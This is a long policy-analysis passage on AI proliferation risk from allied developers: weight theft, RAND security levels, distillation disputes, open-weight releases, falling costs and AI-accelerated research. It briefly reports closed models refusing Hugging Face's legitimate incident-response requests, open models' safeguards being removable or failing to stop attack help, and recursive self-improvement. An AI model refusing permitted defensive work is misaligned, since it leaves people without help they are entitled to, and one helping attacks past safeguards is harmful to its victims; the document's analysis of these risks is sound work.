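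A thief copies a model's weights and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft and cannot get the copy back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the thief can also remove the model's safeguards, as users of an open-weight model can.

A stolen model is of limited use to the thief. Large models need a lot of specialised chips, and someone with only a few can run only a few copies. Stolen weights also become outdated quickly. A language model from 2023 is already far behind the best ones, whereas Iran was still running centrifuges descended from Khan's stolen designs decades after he took them. Stolen nuclear technology can therefore stay useful for much longer, though it takes longer to become useful.

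People can take other things from a developer too.

| What somebody takes | What they gain | What they still need | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, with safeguards they can remove | Chips and software to run it | No |
| Methods | Knowledge of how to train similar models more cheaply | Chips, data, staff and time | No |
| Unauthorised access | Use of the model on the developer's own servers | A way to keep the access | Mostly, by closing the account |
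| Outputs for distillation | Part of the model's ability, in a model of their own | A model to train and chips to train it | No, but it can block further collection |

A thief may gain as much from a developer's methods as from its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer two years behind that obtained all the advances it had missed could get the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. But developers published many of those advances, so a thief would gain only from the secret ones.

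Methods are also harder to protect than weights. Weights fill a large file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, but an important idea may be short enough to explain in one conversation. It may also be in code, internal documents and the memories of former employees. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought leaks through people were highly feasible for every kind of attacker, including the least capable.

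In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor that does it without permission gets an imitation that may be good at some tasks and poor at others. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the imitation is also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons.

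### How well developers protect their weights

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists and the developer's own employees |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in most of their standard operations |
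| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND's benchmark has two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because a thief who bribes an employee may be able to bypass even good encryption. RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5. The experts it interviewed agreed fairly well about the two lowest levels but very little about the highest. Some thought RAND's SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would stop a determined superpower.

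That was the position in mid-2024, and SL5 was still a goal in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of its requirements. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that includes security staff from the leading developers and wants those developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They have in mind an attack resembling the work of 1,000 experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft would keep the most sensitive models on networks with no outside connection and physically limit how fast data can leave. They note that the AI chips on sale still lack some of the necessary protections, and they do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

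Developers do not publish tested scores on RAND's scale, and *Security*, a talk by a member of the task force, notes that nobody has publicly stated which level the laboratories have reached. The best available evidence is the companies' stated targets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models, which is meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covers state-sponsored hackers only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. That sounds roughly like SL3. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against theft by states, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically. The same evaluation gave the company only 10 per cent for setting measurable thresholds for containing its models, so an outsider would have trouble checking whether it met even the lower standard.

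Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it is sensible to try to stop a superpower from stealing models. Doing so could take years and would force American companies to part with many of their foreign researchers. They would aim only to stop terrorists and employees who want to release a model on principle. They also think that publicly releasing a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because a public copy is available to everyone.

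### Leaks and accusations

RAND counted one definite leak of a leading model by 2024 and arguably a second. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody soon posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

Both leaks apparently came from copies that the developer had given to outsiders. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate weakness because a model can leak through them even if the developer's own data centre is well secured. Neither case involved a foreign intelligence agency, but that is only slightly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of sophisticated state attacks.

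The accusations of 2026 mostly concern distillation. OpenAI had already accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of it in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's September report linked more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July alone, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

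On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies called the practice a core part of several companies' strategy and said it had helped Chinese models narrow the gap. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

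China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation the next day. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards. Four of the companies did not immediately respond to a reporter's request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

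The ministry called the accusation baseless but also defended distillation as normal, so it is unclear whether it denies the companies' alleged conduct or only objects to calling it an attack. The American figures come mainly from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and, as Semafor notes, has consistently supported restrictions on exports to China. The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much ability the Chinese models gained. EconoTimes points out that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI overall.

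Developers have some defences against distillation. The three agencies recommend watching for unusual accounts, altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training, and sharing information between companies. Anthropic reported in October that, in early results, its new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Developers have no comparable defence once a model's weights have been stolen or leaked.

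### Whether a friend would be an easier target

A friendly entrant would probably start with weaker security than the leading American developers, though there are reasons to expect the opposite. It would have less experience of serious attacks. The agencies' advisory drew on what several American companies and three government bodies knew about the same attackers, and few allies' intelligence services could match that knowledge. The entrant would also have less money and would be tempted to spend it on catching up. Much of the burden of good security is slower work, since researchers can no longer share files and ideas freely.

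A newcomer would have the advantage of being able to plan for security from the start. Thiergart and colleagues stress that companies cannot quickly add secure buildings and suitable hardware to what they already have. An ally that began building data centres in 2027 might end up with more secure ones than an American company that had to convert its old ones. The ally might also attract fewer thieves, because they would presumably rather steal the best model.

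If several allies shared a programme, each might want its own copy of the weights, and each copy would be another place to steal them from. The draft standard confines each secure area for weights to a single site and requires staff to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it impractical to train one model across distant data centres. The allies would have to choose one country to hold the weights or accept lower security.

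The number of developers matters for theft even more than for accidents. Suppose three American developers have models of similar ability, and each has a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance that at least one of them does is 5.9 per cent, as in the accident example. If a fourth developer in a friendly country has a comparable model and a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights, the total rises to 15.3 per cent. These figures are invented and treat thefts as independent. But a thief needs only one copy and can look for the easiest place to get it, so excellent security at the other three may just send the thief to the fourth.

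How much the friend adds to the risk of theft depends on who the thief is. Suppose the American developers are at SL3 and the friend is at SL2, with models of similar ability.

| Thief | American developers | Friendly developer | Extra risk from the friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Probably safe | Probably safe | Very little |
| Criminal group, terrorists or an employee | Probably safe | Vulnerable | A lot |
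| State agency, standard operation | Vulnerable | More vulnerable | Some |
| Superpower, top-priority operation | Very vulnerable | Very vulnerable | Little |

If China can already steal any model it wants from California, a badly guarded laboratory in Europe makes little difference to what China has. A friend's poor security matters more for thieves that American developers can keep out. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the danger of public release, these thieves may be the most worrying, because a criminal group or an angry employee is more likely than an intelligence service to put the weights online. Every new developer also has its own employees, any one of whom might leak the weights.

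### Helping an ally to guard its models

The likelihood of theft depends heavily on how well the owner guards its models, and an ally can be easier to help with this than a rival. The United States could share intelligence about hackers, help vet the ally's staff and test its defences. Some cooperation had begun by late 2026. Ten governments signed a declaration in November proposing a working group on AI security, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026).

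This is a good reason not to treat the risk of theft as fixed, but a weaker defence of friendliness. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme. Russia was not an ally, but Washington helped because it feared where the material might end up. It could help China guard dangerous AI models for the same reason.

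Friendliness may also be less useful for preventing theft and leakage than it seems. The United States cannot give an ally SL5 security until someone has achieved it, which will be 2028 at the earliest on the task force's timetable. Allies that want their own models because they no longer trust Washington to supply them may not want American inspectors in the rooms where they keep the weights. Washington may not insist on inspections if it needs the ally for something else, as it needed Pakistan.

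Barnett and Scher examine a possible future that gives a weak reason to leave an ally's weights poorly guarded. In it, states keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This largely requires security that keeps out terrorists and criminals but lets rival states see how far a project has got, so an ally with impenetrable laboratories would make its rivals more nervous. The reason is weak because Barnett and Scher doubt that such an arrangement would be stable.

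### When the model is not worth stealing

A thief gains almost nothing by stealing a model that is worse than one anybody can download. RAND likewise leaves published models out of its report because guarding particular copies of them no longer achieves anything. Most friendly entrants have models that are worse than the capable ones Chinese companies have published, or not much better. For now, stealing a typical South Korean or French model would add very little to the danger.

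There are some exceptions. A model that trails the best public ones overall may still be better at one dangerous task, for example because a defence ministry trained it on secret data. An ally might also hold the weights of an American frontier model on its own computers, so a thief could steal them from a country that had never built such a model. And if the friendly developer catches up, it may be protecting a valuable model with its old security.

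Methods are the most important exception, because a developer with few chips has a strong reason to get more out of them. Suppose the Japanese venture Noetra discovered a training method that halved the computing power it needed. Its own model might still be too mediocre to be worth stealing, but a rival with ten times as many chips could use the method, if it worked at that scale, to train a far better model than Noetra could.

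## Sale, publication and falling cost

A dangerous technology can also spread because its owner sells it or gives it away. In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, and West Germany agreed to sell Brazil both that technology and uranium enrichment. The sellers wanted export earnings and work for their nuclear industries, not to harm the United States. Under American pressure South Korea gave up its plant in 1976, and France backed out of the Pakistani deal in 1978.

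Washington had time to object because a plant must be built before anyone can use it, but other people can start using an AI model almost as soon as its developer publishes the weights.

### Why governments could control nuclear trade

The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argued in *International Security* in 2019 that competition between suppliers largely determines how far nuclear weapons spread. Sellers want market share, so a buyer can play them off against one another to get better technology on looser terms. The great powers try to limit this competition by restricting what suppliers may sell and attaching safeguards to the rest.

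Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974, when the market was fairly free, and only two between 1975 and 1990, when the superpowers cooperated better. Both numbers are small, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, so the tighter market can't explain the whole difference. She expects control to get harder as power spreads among more states, which is discouraging for efforts to organise AI suppliers in the same way.

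Nuclear suppliers also sold a product well suited to inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so its inspectors know how large a discrepancy to look for. They compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits. The exporting countries that had tightened their rules after India's test later promised not to approve sales that one of the others had refused.

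Little of this applies to a published model. Copying it uses up no material that an inspector could count. An AI developer also hopes to sell to millions of people and companies, whereas a government deciding whether to allow a reactor sale has one buyer to investigate.

However, an AI developer can sell access to a model while keeping the weights on its own servers, much as a country can export a reactor but refuse to export an enrichment plant. The developer can then watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model if somebody finds a serious flaw. Distillation weakens this control but leaves the developer with most of it. The danger from permitted spread therefore depends mainly on whether friendly developers publish their weights.

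### What friendly developers have published

Many AI developers publish their models' weights. On 6 October 2026, the French company Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, a model with about a trillion weights, and on 29 October it published them. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, anyone may train the model further and use it commercially, but a company needs a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service.

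The table also lists some earlier releases from other countries friendly to the United States. None of these models was at the frontier. Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that allows almost any use.

| Developer | Model | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | Large 4 | October 2026 | Modified MIT licence, with limits on hosting |
| Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates | Falcon 180B | September 2023 | Its own licence, with limits on hosting |
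| MBZUAI and G42, United Arab Emirates | K2 Think | September 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| LG AI Research, South Korea | EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | Non-commercial use only |
| SK Telecom, South Korea | A.X K1 | About January 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Swiss public universities | Apertus | September 2025 | Apache 2.0 |

No law seems to have forced any of these developers to publish. South Korea probably came closest to requiring it, because the teams that won state support in August 2025 had offered to let other companies use their models commercially. Falcon and Apertus come from public institutions, so publishing them was in effect government policy. European Union law exempts freely licensed models from some rules, according to news.at, but not if they pose a systemic risk, and it is unclear from Mistral's documents whether Large 4 does.

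The licences constrain businesses but hardly affect criminals. A hosting company that sold Large 4 without permission would risk a lawsuit from Mistral, but someone who uses a private copy to break into a hospital's computers has already accepted much worse legal risks.

### Why a follower might publish

A company with the best model can charge a high price because nobody else sells anything as good, and it would lose that advantage by publishing the weights. A company with a weaker model has less to lose, since customers who want the best model will already go elsewhere. It can attract users with free weights and earn money from hosting, support or custom versions.

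Mistral's business fits this description. The company is pitching its Large 4 model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). A customer with its own copy need not worry that the US government or a supplier will switch it off. Mistral still earns money by charging companies that want to host the model for others.

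The analyst firm RedMonk found other motives for publishing models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Nvidia publishes them to sell more chips, IBM to sell consulting and software, and Alibaba and Google to bring customers to their cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic have to justify very high valuations by selling access at a profit, so they have more reason to keep their best models scarce.

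RedMonk's history of licences suggests that the motive to publish models openly weakens as a follower catches up. The Chinese company Moonshot imposed stricter terms on Kimi K3 than on Kimi K2. Alibaba released a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 but restricted commercial use of the largest version. Developers are also waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and @IT reports that their reasons for waiting have become more commercial and less about safety.

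If friendly entrants follow the same pattern, they will publish most freely while their models are least dangerous. That is somewhat reassuring, but American officials could not rely on it. Mistral says it is committed to building "the world's most capable models and releasing them openly", which would mean publishing frontier models if it ever built them. A government that had paid for a model might also want it published for reasons other than profit.

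### How a capability gets cheaper

Even if every developer kept its weights secret, more organisations would become able to build a model of any given ability, because the cost of reaching that ability falls over time. The cost of matching a company's old model can fall sharply even while the company spends more each year on its newest one.

Costs have fallen partly because hardware has improved. The computing power a developer gets per dollar has doubled roughly every two to two and a half years, though estimates vary. Better training methods have cut costs faster. The estimate cited earlier, that they halve the computing power needed about every eight months, has an uncertainty range of about 5 to 14 months. It is also an average, and some methods save much more on very large training runs than on small ones, so a newcomer with little money may gain less than the average.

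Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion today and ten organisations in the world can afford it. In the slow case, better methods halve the cost every 14 months and cheaper chips halve it every 30 months. After two years, the cost has fallen by a factor of 2^(24/14) × 2^(24/30), or about 5.7. In the fast case, the halving times are 5 and 24 months, and the cost falls by a factor of 2^(24/5) × 2^(24/24), or about 56, over the same period.

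The number of organisations that can then afford the model depends on how many have smaller budgets. A simple assumption is that halving the price doubles the number of possible buyers. A more cautious one is that the price has to fall to a quarter of its original level before the number doubles.

| Case | Cost after two years | Organisations, if halving the price doubles them | Organisations, on the cautious assumption |
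|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $175 million | 57 | 24 |
| Fast | $18 million | About 560 | 75 |

The starting figures are invented, and a developer needs skilled staff and a supplier willing to sell it chips as well as money. But the difference between 24 organisations and about 560 is large enough to change policy, because several hundred developers almost certainly could not sign an agreement that 24 might conceivably sign.

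Nuclear technology became cheaper too. The centrifuge that Khan copied uses much less power than the older method of enriching uranium and is easier to hide. But that change took decades, and a bomb still needs a minimum amount of fissile material, which somebody has to make.

Models also get cheaper to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the prices of Chinese open-weight models with those of American closed models of similar ability at computer security tasks. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

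The price fell by a factor of about 2.5 in one comparison and 45 in the other. These are advertised prices, which include whatever profit or loss each company accepts, and the testers didn't use the Chinese companies' own services, so the true costs may differ. No single rate describes how fast AI is getting cheaper to use, and extrapolating from the DeepSeek figure would probably give a badly wrong estimate.

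Publication lowers the cost of entry much faster than any of these trends. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. The model's instructions show how to run it on eight. Anyone who can rent eight such chips can now run a model they could not have trained.

### How far open-weight models trail

The most capable open-weight models come mostly from China. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by four months on average, or 8 points on its index, which combines many tests.

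The four-month lag may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. They trail by about 8 points, and OpenAI's models took more than eight months to gain that much, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two measures can differ because the frontier advances in jumps. An open model may have matched a closed one released four months earlier, just before a much better closed model came out. The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's table, the range for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap, though some of the error probably affects all the models equally.

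AISI's comparison covers only computer security. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. The testers gave the models 70 short tasks, from ones a beginner with some technical background could do to ones that need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

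The models also had to break into simulated networks without human help. The most demanding example required 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not the best model of its time, so "four to seven months" understates how far V4-Pro lags on this test.

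The simulated networks had no defenders, unlike real ones. The researchers made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may have slightly underestimated what these models can do. They also warn that their results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Later results don't show the gap steadily closing. In July the American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that in a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on computer security.

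The gap looks smaller on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. All such comparisons leave out unreleased models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private ones.

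### If China publishes anyway

These figures support a serious objection. If anyone can download a Chinese model only a few months behind the frontier, a friendly country that publishes a worse one adds almost nothing to the danger. Publication would still do harm, but that harm would not be a reason to refuse the friendly country.

Large 4 shows how strong the objection is at present. By Mistral's own account, the model scored 51 per cent on a test of finding, reproducing and fixing security flaws. Two Chinese open-weight models scored 56 and 57. Large 4 led the open models on one private coding test, but only by 19.7 per cent to 19.3. An attacker who already had the Chinese models would gain very little from Large 4.

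Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, which is already available to attackers, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The attacks worked on six releases of the browser and cost about $1,000 each. Keeping Mistral from publishing would not have stopped anyone from doing this.

An allied developer's open release could still do damage if the model were more dangerous than the Chinese ones. Suppose the best Chinese open model is four months behind the frontier and an allied developer publishes one that is only one month behind. Attackers then get the new ability three months earlier. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models, and the allied release would cut that time from four months to one.

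Poorer safeguards are a less convincing reason to single out a friend's release, because users can often remove an open model's safeguards. Claims about safeguards are also hard to interpret. In Mistral's tests, Large 4 refused 97 per cent of harmful hacking requests and Kimi K3 refused 94 per cent. But the British and American evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. A model that refuses a standard set of harmful prompts may therefore still help a determined user.

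The objection also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. They have started to tighten their licences, they may want more income as they catch up, and the Chinese government could decide that some models are too valuable or dangerous to release. If they stopped, a friendly country's next release might be the most capable open-weight model in the world, even if that country had not changed its policy.

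The extra risk from a friend's publication therefore depends on what other developers have already published by then. The objection is right about Large 4, but an official who accepted a programme because Chinese models made it harmless would need to check again before each release. The objection also doesn't support the idea that trust in the owner makes publication safe, since the same reasoning would excuse a release by an unfriendly country.

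### The case for openness

Open weights have benefits that are easy to miss in a comparison with nuclear exports. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer can't later change or withdraw the version the hospital depends on. AISI adds that some safety research needs access to the weights. Outside researchers could look for hidden misalignment that the developer's tests missed, though nobody could recall the model if they found it after publication.

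Openness also helped in the Hugging Face break-in. The company asked closed frontier models to help it respond to the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT, so it used an open-weight GLM model instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI-safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated. He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week while a hospital cannot.

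Both could be right about different defenders. Publication helps defenders like Hugging Face, which had engineers who could put a powerful model to work within days. It leaves slower defenders more exposed, such as a small hospital that may take months to install an ordinary security update.

The argument from competition is easier to accept. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think recent open models can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic rich, whereas they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025 for valuable work. @IT puts the cost of Kimi K3 at about half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In October DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices again as American companies released new open models, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Customers gain from this competition, but it can also lead developers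 to hurry and spend less on safety.

Independence may be the most important benefit for friendly countries. An ally that can download a good model, keep it and adapt it has less reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on its own frontier programme. Publication could therefore reduce the number of developers that might have a serious accident, but it would also give the model to everybody else. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the published model is and whether the ally would accept one that is a few months old.

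Developers could keep many of these benefits and reduce the risk by letting outsiders test a model before publishing it. Mistral gave the public a preview of Large 4 about three weeks before it published the weights. But it kept training the model during those weeks, so people who used the preview had not tested the published version. The model's score on one test of computer tasks rose from 28 to 41 per cent over that period.

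## Capability that keeps growing after acceptance

When the United States began sharing nuclear secrets with Britain in 1958, American officials could make a fair guess at how far the British programme would go. Britain never had many more than 500 warheads, while the United States had about 31,000 by the mid-1960s. Nobody can make a similar guess about a friendly country's AI programme. The developer will replace its model within months, probably with a more capable one, so a government that accepts the programme also accepts later models it has had no chance to examine.

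Nuclear programmes also change after acceptance, as Washington's recent worries about Pakistan's missiles show. But that change took decades, and there were reasons to expect most arsenals to stop growing.

### Why more warheads add little

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage to the attacker. Countries usually put these weapons on submarines, which are hard to find. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. Once a country can retaliate like this, extra weapons would mostly hit targets that the others had already destroyed.

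Each additional nuclear warhead soon adds little destruction. In the late 1960s, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill about 30 per cent of its people and destroy 76 per cent of its industry. Doubling the number to 800 raised those figures to 39 and 77 per cent.

Some scholars think nuclear superiority still matters. Matthew Kroenig argues that a country with more weapons can destroy more of its enemy's before they are launched, so it has less to fear from a war and can take a firmer line in a crisis. He found that the side with more warheads usually did better in past crises between nuclear states. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, however, found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than others when they used threats to make another country give something up. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors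 and more accurate missiles may make it easier to destroy an arsenal before its owner can use it, so a second strike that is secure today may not stay secure.

The dissent is mainly about rivals with large arsenals. Even if Kroenig is right, the United States had little reason to fear that France would build a superior arsenal. AI has no known counterpart to the secure second strike, a level beyond which more capability adds little. An AI model can also help build the next one, whereas a stockpile of bombs doesn't help much in making better bombs.

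### How fast the frontier is moving

The broadest measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, used earlier to compare open and closed models. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this training have improved by 6 points a year.

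METR measures a model's task horizon by timing human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finding the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative, because METR had put the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

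That estimate was very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing someone. Opus 4.6 could also do most of the tasks, which made it hard to tell a very good model from an even better one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

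METR published results from a harder set of tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

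Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

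### A follower two years later

Suppose Washington accepts an allied developer that is one year behind the frontier and stays exactly one year behind. With the frontier advancing 14 points a year, the developer's best model starts 14 points below today's best, matches it after a year, and is 14 points above it after two. The officials who accepted the programme would have had no experience of a system that capable, because none existed at the time.

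The next table repeats this calculation for other lags. Its last column assumes that the frontier starts to move twice as fast on the day of acceptance. All positions are relative to today's best model.

| Constant lag | At acceptance | Two years later, at 14 points a year | Two years later, at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level | 28 above | 56 above |
| Six months | 7 below | 21 above | 42 above |
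| One year | 14 below | 14 above | 28 above |
| Two years | 28 below | Level | Level |

The same exercise with task horizons gives more vivid but less reliable results. Suppose the follower starts with a model like Opus 4.5, which could do five-hour tasks half the time. If its horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years and reaches 320 hours, or eight working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, which was METR's older estimate, it reaches only about 54 hours.

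A follower with too few chips might fall steadily further behind, in which case these figures overstate the capability it would have. Followers that don't fall further behind would still trail the leader. That gap affects whether the leading model's owner could dominate other countries, because this depends on what those countries have. It matters less for how much damage a misaligned model could do, which depends largely on the model's own ability, although defenders would also have better models by then.

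### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and may be better at research than the last. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Progress may not keep accelerating, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

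The parts of research that AI can't speed up limit the overall gain. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast. The project now takes about 54 days, which is 1.85 times as fast. If AI could speed up 90 per cent of the work by the same factor, the project would take 17.5 days, or 5.7 times as fast. A company might therefore see modest gains for a while and then large ones as AI took over the slow parts.

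The best evidence on the actual speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI.

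The company's own estimates had been somewhat lower. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5. METR's calculation from the company's capability index gave a higher figure, 1.9, partly because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. The 100-day example shows that even if the staff were right about their own work, the whole company could still be moving only about twice as fast.

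There are good reasons not to treat the doubling as established. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR noted that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

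Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributing much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't flatly contradict METR, since training compute is only one of the things a company can spend more on. Epoch AI's straight line since 2024 also fits one company speeding up while the industry's frontier did not, although it can't include models that companies haven't released.

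OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the share of individual two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI stresses that people remain central to the work.

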